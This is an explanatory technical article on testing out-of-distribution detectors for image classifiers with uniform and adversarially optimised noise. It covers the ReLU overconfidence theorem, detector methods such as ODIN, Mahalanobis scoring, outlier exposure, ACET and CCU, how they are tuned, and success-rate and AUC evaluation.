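# Testing out-of-distribution detectors on uniform and adversarial noise with success rate and AUC

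## Why detectors are tested on noise

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. After training on labelled examples, it returns a probability for each class when given any picture of the right size. The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the confidence of a classifier with M classes cannot fall below 1/M. For a classifier of the ten digits, the minimum is 10%, which occurs when every digit gets the same probability.

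Suppose someone points an app for naming garden birds at a coffee mug. The app has no category for mugs, so it has to divide its probability among robins, wrens and the other birds on its list. The mug is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning it belongs to none of the classes or kinds of data on which the developers trained the classifier. The app should report low confidence. If it returns "robin, 98%" instead, it is overconfident, and the number alone doesn't distinguish the mug from a robin. A person holding the mug will notice the error, but there may be nobody to notice it when the output goes straight to another machine.

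An out-of-distribution detector should catch such inputs. It gives every input a score, accepts inputs that score above a threshold, and flags those below. Here, a higher score means the input looks more in-distribution. The operator usually sets the threshold on in-distribution data, for instance so that the detector accepts 95% of bird photographs held back from training. The simplest score is the confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed as a baseline for other methods in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

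Only the order of the scores matters for such a detector. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed Gaussian noise (pixel values drawn from a bell curve) to a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, which is absurd as a probability. Yet a random digit still scored higher than a random noise image about 90% of the time. For uniform noise, whose pixel values are equally likely to fall anywhere in the allowed range, the average confidence was 83% and the digit scored higher 99% of the time. So an overconfident classifier can still provide a useful detector, as long as real images score higher than noise. But the margin is thin, and it disappears if confidence on unfamiliar inputs can reach 1.

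### A theorem about ReLU networks

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that it can, for the kind of network behind most image classifiers of the time. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, replaces a negative number by zero and leaves a positive one alone. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise affine. Its input space splits into finitely many regions with flat sides, and inside any one region the raw class outputs, or logits, follow a single formula,

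$$f(x) = Vx + a,$$

where the matrix $V$ has one row per class and $a$ is a list of constants. Convolutions, pooling and skip connections do not change this. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum.

The theorem requires that no region's matrix $V$ contain two identical rows. Under this condition, for almost every input $x$, the probability that the network assigns to one class at the scaled input $\alpha x$ tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows without limit. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it in all the outer regions.

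The proof follows the ray from the origin through $x$, which consists of the points $\alpha x$ with $\alpha \ge 0$. This ray may cross many regions, but it must eventually stay in one, because there are only finitely many regions and it can't return to one it has left. It can't return because the regions are convex, so a region that contains two points of the ray also contains every point between them.

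In that last region the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the class's row of $V$, so it changes linearly with $\alpha$ and has slope $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. Since no two rows are the same, two classes tie for the largest slope only on a set of inputs of measure zero (hence "almost every"). For every other input, one class, $k^*$, has the largest slope, so its logit eventually exceeds all the others and the gap keeps growing with $\alpha$, whatever the constants $a_k$ are.

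What remains is the softmax, which depends only on the differences between logits:

$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{\alpha\langle v_l - v_{k^*},\, x\rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}}.$$

Every exponent in the sum tends to minus infinity, so the sum tends to 0 and the probability tends to 1. With two classes, equal constants and a difference in slope of only 0.1, the winning class already has a probability of about 99.995% when $\alpha$ reaches 100.

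Adjusting the output afterwards does not help. A common correction divides all logits by a constant, the temperature, but if the largest logit's lead over the others grows without limit, it still does so after the division. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that several more elaborate uncertainty measures, including some computed from a set of ReLU networks, also converge to a fixed value far from the data.

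Training on unrelated images does not remove the problem either. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, multiplied uniform noise by 10,000 and fed it to networks trained with outlier exposure, which teaches a network to give near-uniform class probabilities on a large set of unrelated images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a threshold that accepted 95% of the real images also accepted all of the scaled noise. They then added an extra class whose logit grows with the square of the network's internal features, so that it exceeds the other logits on inputs far from the training data. With this class, the networks accepted none of the scaled noise.

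*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that the scope of such results is often overstated, and notes that this theorem concerns ReLU networks. Rashid and colleagues point out that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations separately for each input, keeps the later logits bounded, so one logit's lead over the others cannot grow without limit. Batch normalisation may not prevent this, because it bounds the logits only for the training set. Hendrycks and Gimpel's networks used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, but they were still overconfident on noise.

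Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave in the opposite way. The logit of such a network is a weighted sum of bumps, each centred on a training point $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma\lVert x - x_l\rVert^2}.$$

Far from all the training points, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the softmax returns nearly 1/M for each class. Hein and colleagues also proved this, giving an explicit distance beyond which the probabilities stay within any chosen margin of uniform. A classifier therefore doesn't have to be confident far from its training data.

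However, RBF networks classify images poorly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tried to build deep ones in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, but every model with enough bump-like behaviour to resist manipulation had a high error on its own training data. Later designs often keep the ReLU network and add something that fades with distance. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, relies on a theorem about density models placed on top of ReLU networks. The theorem uses the same argument about rays for the opposite purpose, showing that the density assigned to almost any input falls to zero as the input moves outward.

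### From far-away points to valid images

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images. It relies on scaling inputs up without limit, but pixel values are bounded. If 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, a picture multiplied by 1,000 is no longer a valid image. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a classifier is overconfident on inputs with valid pixel values.

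They scaled uniform noise images until the network's confidence in each reached 99.9%, and recorded the scaling factor. For ordinarily trained networks, the median factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Then they clipped the scaled images back into the valid pixel range. On all three datasets, the ordinary networks gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the clipped images.

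That establishes overconfidence on valid inputs, though some of these inputs are unusual. For SVHN, multiplying uniform noise by 28.1 and clipping it sets about 96% of the values to maximum brightness, so the result mostly concerns nearly white images. At the MNIST factor of 1.5, only a third of the values saturate and the image is still recognisably noise.

The same experiment shows that a network can behave very differently on valid images and on inputs far outside the pixel range. Hein and colleagues also trained networks with their own method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), which searches for the most confidently classified input near each noise image and trains for low confidence there. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, the median factor was 9.9 with both ordinary training and ACET. But after clipping, the share of images above 95% confidence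 was 99.8% with ordinary training and zero with ACET. ACET changed the network's behaviour within the range of real pixel values, but scaling without clipping could still make it overconfident, as the theorem requires.

Noise suits this kind of test because nobody disputes that it is out-of-distribution. The status of a photograph is always open to dispute. CIFAR-100 shares much of its imagery with CIFAR-10, and Hein and colleagues had to remove classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, because they resembled CIFAR-10's. When a detector accepts a photograph as in-distribution, either the detector or the test set may therefore be at fault. Uniform noise avoids this problem because pixel values picked at random have practically no chance of forming a legible digit. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, chose uniform noise because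 they considered such images "obviously out-distribution" for every classification task.

Easy cases have a weakness of their own, which is that a detector can pass them cheaply. Hein and colleagues trained one set of networks for low confidence on noise images without any search around them. On fresh noise of the same kind, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 10.0%, the lowest possible value. Then they let an attack alter each noise image, by up to 0.3 per pixel, so as to raise the confidence as far as it could. The average went to 98.5%. An ACET network tested in the same way rose only from 10.0% to 11.2%. Anyone who had tested on plain noise alone would have rated the two networks equal. (MNIST was an exception: there the network trained without a search stayed at about 10% under attack.)

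### How the noise test developed

Researchers were searching for meaningless images that networks classify confidently before the term "adversarial noise" was in use. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm. One version started from uniform random noise, mutated the images at random, and kept the image with the highest confidence so far for each class. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced images that looked like static to a person but that an MNIST network classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. A network trained on ImageNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over its 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had reached 99%.

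They also tried the natural fix of collecting the fooling images and retraining the network to put them in their own class. They used a second, more regular kind of evolved image for this. On MNIST, 15 rounds of retraining did not help, since evolution kept finding new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%.

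Goodfellow and colleagues replied within the month, in an appendix on "rubbish class examples", and thought the evolutionary algorithms were "overkill". They drew 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 0.5. A standard MNIST network of the period erred on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. A linear classifier with a softmax erred on 59.8%, so depth was not the cause. An RBF network made no errors. They then moved each noise sample one step along the gradient, the direction in which a chosen class's probability rises fastest. On CIFAR-10, a single attempt succeeded 75.3% of the time, averaged over the ten classes.

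This is nearly the same as the later adversarial noise test, since it starts from noise, follows the gradient of the confidence and reports a success rate. Goodfellow and colleagues also found the gap between plain and adversarial noise. A network they trained to make no errors on Gaussian samples still failed one gradient step away from those samples. Meinke and Hein's list of earlier worst-case studies includes Nguyen and colleagues but omits this appendix.

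One gradient step is a weak search. Half the values in a standard Gaussian sample are negative, so the noise samples used on MNIST were not valid images. The cut-off of 0.5 is absolute, so it can't be used to compare detectors whose scores are on different scales.

Two years later, Hendrycks and Gimpel avoided the need for a fixed cut-off by scoring the detector on how well it ranked real images above noise. They routinely tested it on Gaussian and uniform noise, along with photographs and foreign alphabets, but did not search around the noise. Hein and colleagues kept the ranking measure and restored the search, taking 200 gradient steps within a fixed region around each noise image.

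Meinke and Hein turned this into a comparison of ten methods and added a success rate, which is the share of adversarial noise images that score above the median in-distribution test image. On CIFAR-10, a detector based on outlier exposure scored a real image above a uniform noise image 98.8% of the time. After the attack had searched near each of 200 noise images for higher-scoring ones, that figure fell to 0.0% and the success rate was 100%. Meinke and Hein concluded that this kind of worst-case analysis should become standard when evaluating out-of-distribution detectors.

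## Preparing the detectors for a fair comparison

Meinke and Hein compared ten methods on five in-distribution datasets: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). Each method needed a trained network, a definite score and fixed settings before testing on noise, and several choices at this stage affect which method performs best.

In the formulas below, $x$ is an image, $M$ is the number of classes, $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$, $p_k(x)$ is that class's softmax probability, and $s(x)$ is the detector score.

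### Scores from an ordinary classifier

The baseline runs the image through the network once and keeps the largest probability:

$$s_{\text{conf}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x).$$

Apart from the threshold, it has no settings to tune.

ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", uses the same trained network and adds two operations. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, first divide the logits by a temperature $T$:

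$$p_k(x;T) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)/T}}.$$

Dividing the logits by $T$ can change which of two images scores higher, though it never changes the predicted class of either. Suppose a ten-class network is given a photograph of a cat, and the "cat" logit exceeds the "dog" logit by 2 and each of the other eight by 20. For an unfamiliar image, the top logit exceeds each of the other nine by 6. At $T = 1$, the cat scores 88.1% and the unfamiliar image 97.8%, which is the wrong order. At $T = 1{,}000$, the cat scores higher, with 10.16% against 10.05%.

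The reason is that, for large $T$,

$$\max_k p_k(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{M}\left(1 + \frac{f_{\max}(x) - \bar f(x)}{T}\right),$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the average of the logits. Ordinary confidence depends mostly on the closest rival to the winning class. At a high temperature, the score depends on how far the winner stands above the average.

ODIN's second operation alters the image slightly before scoring it:

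$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(x;T)\big), \qquad s_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = \max_k p_k(\tilde x;T).$$

ODIN moves every pixel value up or down by $\varepsilon$, whichever raises the score. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced to make classifiers err, takes a step of the same form to lower the probability of the correct class. ODIN's step raises the probability of the class the network already rates most likely, so it doesn't need a label. The step helps because it tends to raise the score more for in-distribution images than for others. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images and tested on crops from TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The share of crops accepted fell from 34.7% with plain confidence to 4.3% with ODIN. For uniform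 noise it fell from 23.5% to zero.

An attacker trying to get noise past the detector would also move the image towards higher confidence. Hein and colleagues mention this step when they argue that ODIN cannot detect the far-away inputs in their theorem.

Mahalanobis scoring ignores the probabilities and looks at the network's features, the list of activations $\phi(x)$ in the penultimate layer, from which the last layer computes the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class over the training images, and one covariance matrix for all classes together:

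$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{i:\,y_i = k}\big(\phi(x_i)-\mu_k\big)\big(\phi(x_i)-\mu_k\big)^{\top}.$$

The score of a new image is minus its squared distance to the nearest class average:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_k \, -\big(\phi(x)-\mu_k\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_k\big).$$

The inverse covariance scales each deviation relative to the usual spread. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 1 in a feature with variance 4 adds 0.25 to the squared distance, while the same deviation in a feature with variance 0.01 adds 100.

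Lee and colleagues justify the shared covariance by a link to the softmax. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes have the same covariance, comparing two classes cancels the quadratic terms and leaves a function that is linear in the features, as in a softmax layer. They also found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest average was about as accurate as using the softmax.

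A distance has an advantage over a probability for detection, because an image can be far from every boundary between classes, which makes the classifier confident, and still be far from all the images of the predicted class.

The full method also perturbs the image as ODIN does, but to reduce the distance, and it repeats the calculation at several layers of the network. The final score is a weighted sum of the layers' scores, with weights from a logistic regression fitted on in-distribution and OOD examples.

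### Classifiers trained on out-of-distribution images

Outlier exposure leaves the score as plain confidence and changes the training. Alongside the labelled images $(x_i, y_i)$, the network sees images $z$ from some large unrelated collection, and the training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\log p_k(z)\right].$$

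The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when every class has probability $1/M$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. When Hein and colleagues trained networks on plain noise, without any search, they used almost the same objective but penalised the logarithm of the largest probability rather than the average over classes.

ACET replaces each OOD image in that second term with the worst image near it:

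$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\max_{\lVert u-z\rVert_\infty \le 0.3}\; \max_k \log p_k(u)\right].$$

The condition under the first maximum limits the change in each pixel to 0.3. For every training batch, Hein and colleagues approximate this inner maximisation by projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from $z$, the procedure steps in the direction that raises the confidence, returns to the permitted region if it has left, and repeats. They used 40 steps of 0.0075, which add up to 0.3. Training then adjusts the network's weights to lower the confidence at the image $u$ that the search found. The search is approximate, so a stronger one may later find high-confidence images that training missed.

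CCU, or Certified Certain Uncertainty, is Meinke and Hein's own method. It combines a classifier with two density models. One, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, estimates how probable an image is under the in-distribution, and the other, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$, does the same for a broad collection of other images. The final probability of class $k$ is

$$\hat p_k(x) = \frac{p_k(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{M}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)},$$

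and the score is the largest of these. Here $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of OOD to in-distribution inputs, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. The formula is a weighted average of the classifier's answer and the uniform answer $1/M$.

If a ten-class network is 99% sure of its answer and the in-distribution density is a hundred times the out-of-distribution density, the final confidence is 98.1%. It falls to 54.5% if the two densities are equal, and to 10.9%, just above the 10% minimum, if the in-distribution density is a hundredth of the other. The ranking of the classes stays the same because we add the same amount to each class's score and divide by the same number.

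Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians over pixel values. Meinke and Hein rejected more powerful generative models because nobody could control the densities those models assign far from their training data. The distance to a Gaussian's centre is computed with a covariance matrix, as in Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis scoring, but here the matrix describes pixels instead of features.

The widths of the bumps matter most, and training keeps every bump of the OOD density at least twice as wide as the widest in-distribution bump. Far from the data, the in-distribution density therefore falls much faster than the OOD density. The weight shifts to the uniform prediction, and the confidence approaches $1/M$ even if the underlying ReLU network's own confidence is close to 1. Meinke and Hein use the same structure to prove an upper limit on the confidence over a whole region.

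CCU trains the classifier and the densities together. Without the densities, its training objective reduces to that of outlier exposure, so comparing the two mostly measures what the densities add.

Monte Carlo dropout runs each image through the network several times at test time (seven here), switching off random parts of the network each time, and uses the variance of the outputs as its score. Evidential deep learning replaces the softmax layer and the loss function with versions meant to express uncertainty better. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks (five here). The GAN-based method trains an image generator alongside the classifier to produce images close to the in-distribution data but outside it, and trains the classifier to give these images uniform probabilities.

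### Two kinds of adversarial training

Meinke and Hein describe the five networks in their deep ensemble as "adversarially trained". ACET also "does some kind of adversarial training", but with a different aim.

Ordinary adversarial training starts from a labelled in-distribution image, such as a cat, and looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the classifier err. It then trains the network to answer "cat" anyway:

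$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\!\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\right].$$

ACET starts from an image that has no correct class, searches for a change that makes the classifier confident, and trains the network to stay unsure. Hein and colleagues took the search algorithm from ordinary adversarial training, which is why the names are similar. But ordinary adversarial training only trains the network to classify correctly near its training images, and its objective doesn't involve noise.

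In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier perturb only the outliers during training. They do this because earlier work found that ordinary adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images and tends to weaken OOD detection, and because performance dropped significantly when they tried perturbing in-distribution images in their own training scheme.

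Their scheme is a recent version of outlier exposure that borrows ACET's idea in a cheaper form. It uses the energy, a quantity computed from the logits without a softmax:

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{f_k(x)}.$$

Low energy suggests an in-distribution image. The scheme moves each training outlier $z$ one step towards lower energy, $\hat z = z - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_z E(z))$, before applying the outlier exposure loss. One step takes far less computation than ACET's forty. Accuracy was 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and 74.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.5% and 75.5% for ordinary outlier exposure. The networks were also more robust to attacks on OOD images than those trained with ordinary outlier exposure. However, Botschen and colleagues attacked with a single gradient step, the same kind of step as in training. Meinke and Hein's noise attack takes 500 steps from each of 50 starting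 points, so these results don't show how well the scheme would work against it.

### Orienting the scores and choosing the networks

Mahalanobis distance and the variance from Monte Carlo dropout are both small for familiar images, so for these two methods the attack has to lower the raw score and the AUC calculation has to reverse it. Without the reversal, an AUC of 95% becomes 5%.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives Lee and colleagues' input step as $x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x M(x))$ but mistakenly describes $M(x)$ as the Mahalanobis distance. With that definition, the step would push every image away from the nearest class. In the original formula, $M(x)$ is the negative of the squared distance, so the plus sign is correct.

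The scale of ODIN's scores is also a problem, because at high temperatures its score on a ten-class dataset is close to 10% for every image. A low score therefore doesn't show that ODIN has recognised noise.

The network also matters, because a better classifier usually has better features and more informative probabilities. Meinke and Hein used LeNet, a small convolutional network, for all methods on MNIST. On the other four datasets, they used an 18-layer ResNet for eight methods and VGG, an older design, for Monte Carlo dropout and the GAN-based method. They used VGG for dropout because it is unclear where dropout layers belong in a ResNet, and for the GAN-based method because they could not use it to train a ResNet with an acceptable error (on SVHN, for example, they could not get the error below 30%).

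As a result, these two methods started with much weaker classifiers. On CIFAR-10 both had a test error of 11.7%, compared with 5.6% for the baseline ResNet. On CIFAR-100 their errors were 45.3% and 43.8%, compared with 23.3%. Meinke and Hein conclude that dropout is worse than plain confidence at detecting OOD inputs, but on these datasets they compare dropout on a VGG with confidence on a ResNet. They don't include a plain VGG, which would have separated the effect of dropout from that of the architecture. On MNIST, where every method used LeNet, dropout still ranked below plain confidence on all five OOD test sets. This supports the conclusion about dropout, but not the size of the gap on colour photographs. The figures for the GAN-based method on the colour datasets need the same caution.

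Training and scoring are also separate choices. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017), which introduced the GAN-based method, tested its networks with both ODIN's score and plain confidence. Listing "GAN" and "ODIN" as rivals therefore leaves out the GAN-trained network scored with ODIN.

### Tuning once instead of once per test set

ODIN needs values for $T$ and $\varepsilon$, and the original procedure for choosing them favors the method. Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each OOD test set, tried ten temperatures and 21 step sizes on them, and kept the pair that accepted the fewest of these images as in-distribution. They then reported results on the remaining images of the same set. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this gives each OOD dataset its own step size. Lee and colleagues chose their step size the same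 way, and also fitted their layer weights on examples from the OOD dataset used for testing.

No operator can work this way. The developer of a garden-bird app, for example, doesn't know whether users will photograph mugs, shoes or the inside of a pocket, so they have to choose one setting for all of them.

Lee and colleagues' results show how much the tuning data can matter. They tuned ODIN and Mahalanobis scoring a second time without OOD data, using in-distribution images perturbed by FGSM as the negative examples. The table below gives the AUCs for ResNets in per cent.

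| Trained on / tested against | Plain confidence | ODIN, tuned on the test OOD set | ODIN, tuned on perturbed images | Mahalanobis, tuned on the test OOD set | Mahalanobis, tuned on perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 89.9 | 96.7 | 86.5 | 99.1 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 79.5 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| CIFAR-100 / LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 75.8 | 85.6 | 81.9 | 98.2 | 82.3 |

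On the two SVHN tests, ODIN falls from well above plain confidence to below it. On LSUN, Mahalanobis scoring's lead over ODIN shrinks from 12.6 points to 0.4. Lee and colleagues say their method can be tuned on in-distribution samples "while maintaining its performance". That is roughly true for their CIFAR-10 networks but not for the CIFAR-100 ResNet.

Liang and colleagues, however, state that the choice of OOD images for tuning ODIN seems not to matter. Both findings can be right. Perturbed photographs of cats and lorries are an odd substitute for unfamiliar inputs, and settings tuned on one collection of unrelated photographs may work much better on another.

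Meinke and Hein took the second route, tuning every method once on a subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, and then testing it on other datasets. This removes the advantage of seeing the test set in advance and is the most important step towards fairness in their comparison.

The methods used the collection of tiny images differently. ODIN used it to set two parameters and Mahalanobis scoring used it to set a step size, while plain confidence didn't use it. Outlier exposure, ACET and CCU trained on it, with one tiny image for every in-distribution image in each batch. Over 100 passes through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, they would see about five million tiny images, or 6% of the collection. When outlier exposure beats ODIN on photographs, much of the difference may come from this extra training data.

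Both CIFAR datasets are labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, which also supplies the images for outlier exposure. A CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure has therefore seen many pictures from the same source as CIFAR-100, one of the test datasets meant to be new to it. This may favour the three trained methods on photographs, but it gives them no obvious help against uniform noise.

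Researchers can no longer repeat this setup from the official source, because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it in 2020 over derogatory labels and offensive pictures. For tuning with CIFAR networks, the widely used OOD benchmark OpenOOD uses part of TinyImageNet, a different dataset despite the similar name. For training, one substitute is synthetic outliers, such as the roughly 10,000 images that Botschen and colleagues drew from a generator trained only on the in-distribution data, with settings that make its output differ from that data. Anyone using either substitute in a new comparison would need to retune or retrain every method, because the old settings and results were obtained with 80 Million Tiny Images.

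### Tuning without out-of-distribution data

Tuning a detector without OOD data avoids having to choose an OOD set. *Generalized ODIN* was an early move in this direction, choosing ODIN's step size from in-distribution images alone. This relies on the step tending to raise the scores of in-distribution images more than those of other images.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) study the problem more generally in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*. They first tuned several recent detectors on each of OpenOOD's tuning sets in turn, all of them ordinary image datasets, and found that the detectors' ranking could change with the set. This extends the problem seen in Lee and colleagues' results to choices among ordinary image datasets.

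They solve this by holding back some of the classifier's own classes. For CIFAR-10, they remove one to five of the ten classes at random, train a network on the rest, and treat the removed classes as OOD for that network. They repeat this ten times for each number of removed classes, which gives 50 networks, and look for detector settings that separate familiar from removed classes well on average. They then apply these settings to the original network, which was trained on all ten classes.

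The benefit of tuning on held-back classes instead of noise depends on the detector. KNN scores an image by its distance to nearby training images in feature space and has one setting, the number of neighbours. Its AUC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 92.4% when Mondal and colleagues tuned it on Gaussian noise and 92.5% when they used held-back classes. VRA, which suppresses, amplifies or clips activations according to their size, has three settings. Its AUC was 74.7% after tuning on noise and 91.5% with held-back classes. Mondal and colleagues suggest that detectors with more settings can overfit to an artificial tuning set. But the number of settings can't be the whole explanation, since ODIN has only two and lost 22 points in one of Lee and colleagues' tests.

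Tuning on held-back classes gave mixed results compared with tuning on OpenOOD's chosen images. On the CIFAR-10 test sets that most resemble the training data, the average AUC of the ASH detector rose from 75.3% to 78.0%, while that of PLF fell from 89.7% to 86.8%. Mondal and colleagues call the two approaches generally comparable, which seems fair as an average, but using held-back classes requires training dozens of extra networks. They did not test ODIN or Mahalanobis scoring, so it is still unknown whether held-back classes would give those two detectors good settings.

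Tuning detectors on held-back classes is particularly useful for a test on noise because it avoids exposing them to noise beforehand. Some researchers tune on Gaussian noise because they can generate it without collecting data, but a detector tuned this way has already been adjusted using inputs similar to those in the test.

### Changes to Mahalanobis scoring and ACET

Meinke and Hein tested a reduced form of Mahalanobis scoring that kept the input step but used only the penultimate layer, because the original code for combining layers did not support gradient-based attacks. They found the method weaker than Lee and colleagues had reported, and suggested that the missing layers and the single round of tuning might explain the difference.

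Lee and colleagues' breakdown of their method helps separate these causes. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, the last layer alone had an AUC of 93.9%. Adding the input step raised it by 4.4 points to 98.3%, and then adding the other layers, which Meinke and Hein left out, raised it by 0.8 points to 99.1%. Meinke and Hein also noticed that their CIFAR-10 results depended strongly on the step size, which they could no longer adjust to each test set. Tuning therefore looks like the larger cause, at least for this pair of datasets.

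For adversarial noise, the missing layers could matter more. An attack on the reduced version only has to bring one layer's features close to a class average, while an attack on the full version has to do this for several layers at once, which may or may not be much harder. The comparison shows that single-layer Mahalanobis scoring fails, but it doesn't test the full method. Nor is the original code's blocking of gradients evidence that the full method is robust, because a rewritten version could supply them.

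The departure from ACET's original training favoured the method. Hein and colleagues had trained it around smoothed noise, meaning random or pixel-shuffled images that they blurred and then stretched back to full contrast. Meinke and Hein trained it around tiny images instead, to make the comparison with outlier exposure more meaningful. An appendix covers a second version, ACET2, which they trained around uniform noise with the original limit of 0.3 per pixel.

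The attack succeeded more often against ACET2 than against the tiny-image version on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, even though ACET2 was trained on uniform noise and the test starts from uniform noise. The success rates for ACET2 and the tiny-image version were 64.5% and 0.0% on CIFAR-10, 95.5% and 3.0% on SVHN, and 96.5% and 3.5% on CIFAR-100. Both versions withstood the attack completely only on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

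Meinke and Hein explain that the test searches a large region with a different shape from the one ACET2 trained on, so the two hardly overlap. This accounts for ACET2's failure but not for why the other version withstood the attack, since that network had trained around photographs and its training had presumably covered even less of the regions under attack. Perhaps the greater variety of the tiny images led it to give low confidence on a wider range of inputs, but Meinke and Hein did not test this.

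The strong results listed under "ACET" therefore come from the version trained on tiny images. ACET2 is closer to the published method but used plain uniform noise without the smoothing. If Meinke and Hein had put ACET2 in the main comparison, ACET would have failed on three of the five datasets.

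## Making uniform noise and adversarial noise

After training the detectors and fixing their settings, the tester generates noise images to run them on. Uniform noise can be made with a line or two of code. To make adversarial noise, the tester searches around each uniform noise image for the version that the detector scores highest. The test results depend heavily on the region this search is allowed to cover.

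### Uniform noise and smoothed noise

To make a uniform noise image, the tester draws every pixel value independently from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. A CIFAR or SVHN image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so one noise image takes 3,072 draws. An MNIST image takes 784.

Two uniform noise images differ in nearly every pixel but are almost the same in coarse features such as average brightness. Each value has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289, but the average of 3,072 values has a standard deviation of only 0.005, so about 95% of uniform noise images have an average brightness between 0.49 and 0.51. Neighbouring pixels in these images are uncorrelated, whereas those in a photograph usually have similar values, and a detector could reject uniform noise from this difference alone.

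Hein and colleagues wanted noise with more of the gradual variation found in real pictures. They made half of their images by shuffling the pixels of training images and the other half by drawing pixel values at random. They then blurred each image with a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation between 1.0 and 2.5 pixels. Because blurring reduces contrast, they stretched each image back to the full range from 0 to 1.

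Away from the edges of a uniform noise image, a filter of width $\sigma$ divides the variance of a pixel by about $4\pi\sigma^2$ and gives neighbouring pixels a correlation of about $e^{-1/(4\sigma^2)}$. A width of 1.0 reduces the standard deviation from 0.289 to 0.081 and raises the correlation from 0 to 0.78. A width of 2.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.033 and a correlation of 0.96. Stretching the contrast restores the spread of values but doesn't change the correlation, so the final image has soft blotches instead of static.

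Shuffling the pixels of a real image adds some variety, because it keeps their values and changes only their arrangement. A shuffled MNIST digit, for example, is still mostly black before the blur. Meinke and Hein made their own smoothed noise only from shuffled test-set images.

The two kinds of noise can give different results. On CIFAR-100, Meinke and Hein's ordinary network gave a real image more confidence than a uniform noise image 93.3% of the time, but only 73.4% of the time when the noise was smoothed. The deep ensemble showed the reverse, with 36.6% on uniform noise and 67.5% on smoothed noise. Neither kind is always harder, so a result for "noise" is hard to interpret unless the tester says how the noise was made.

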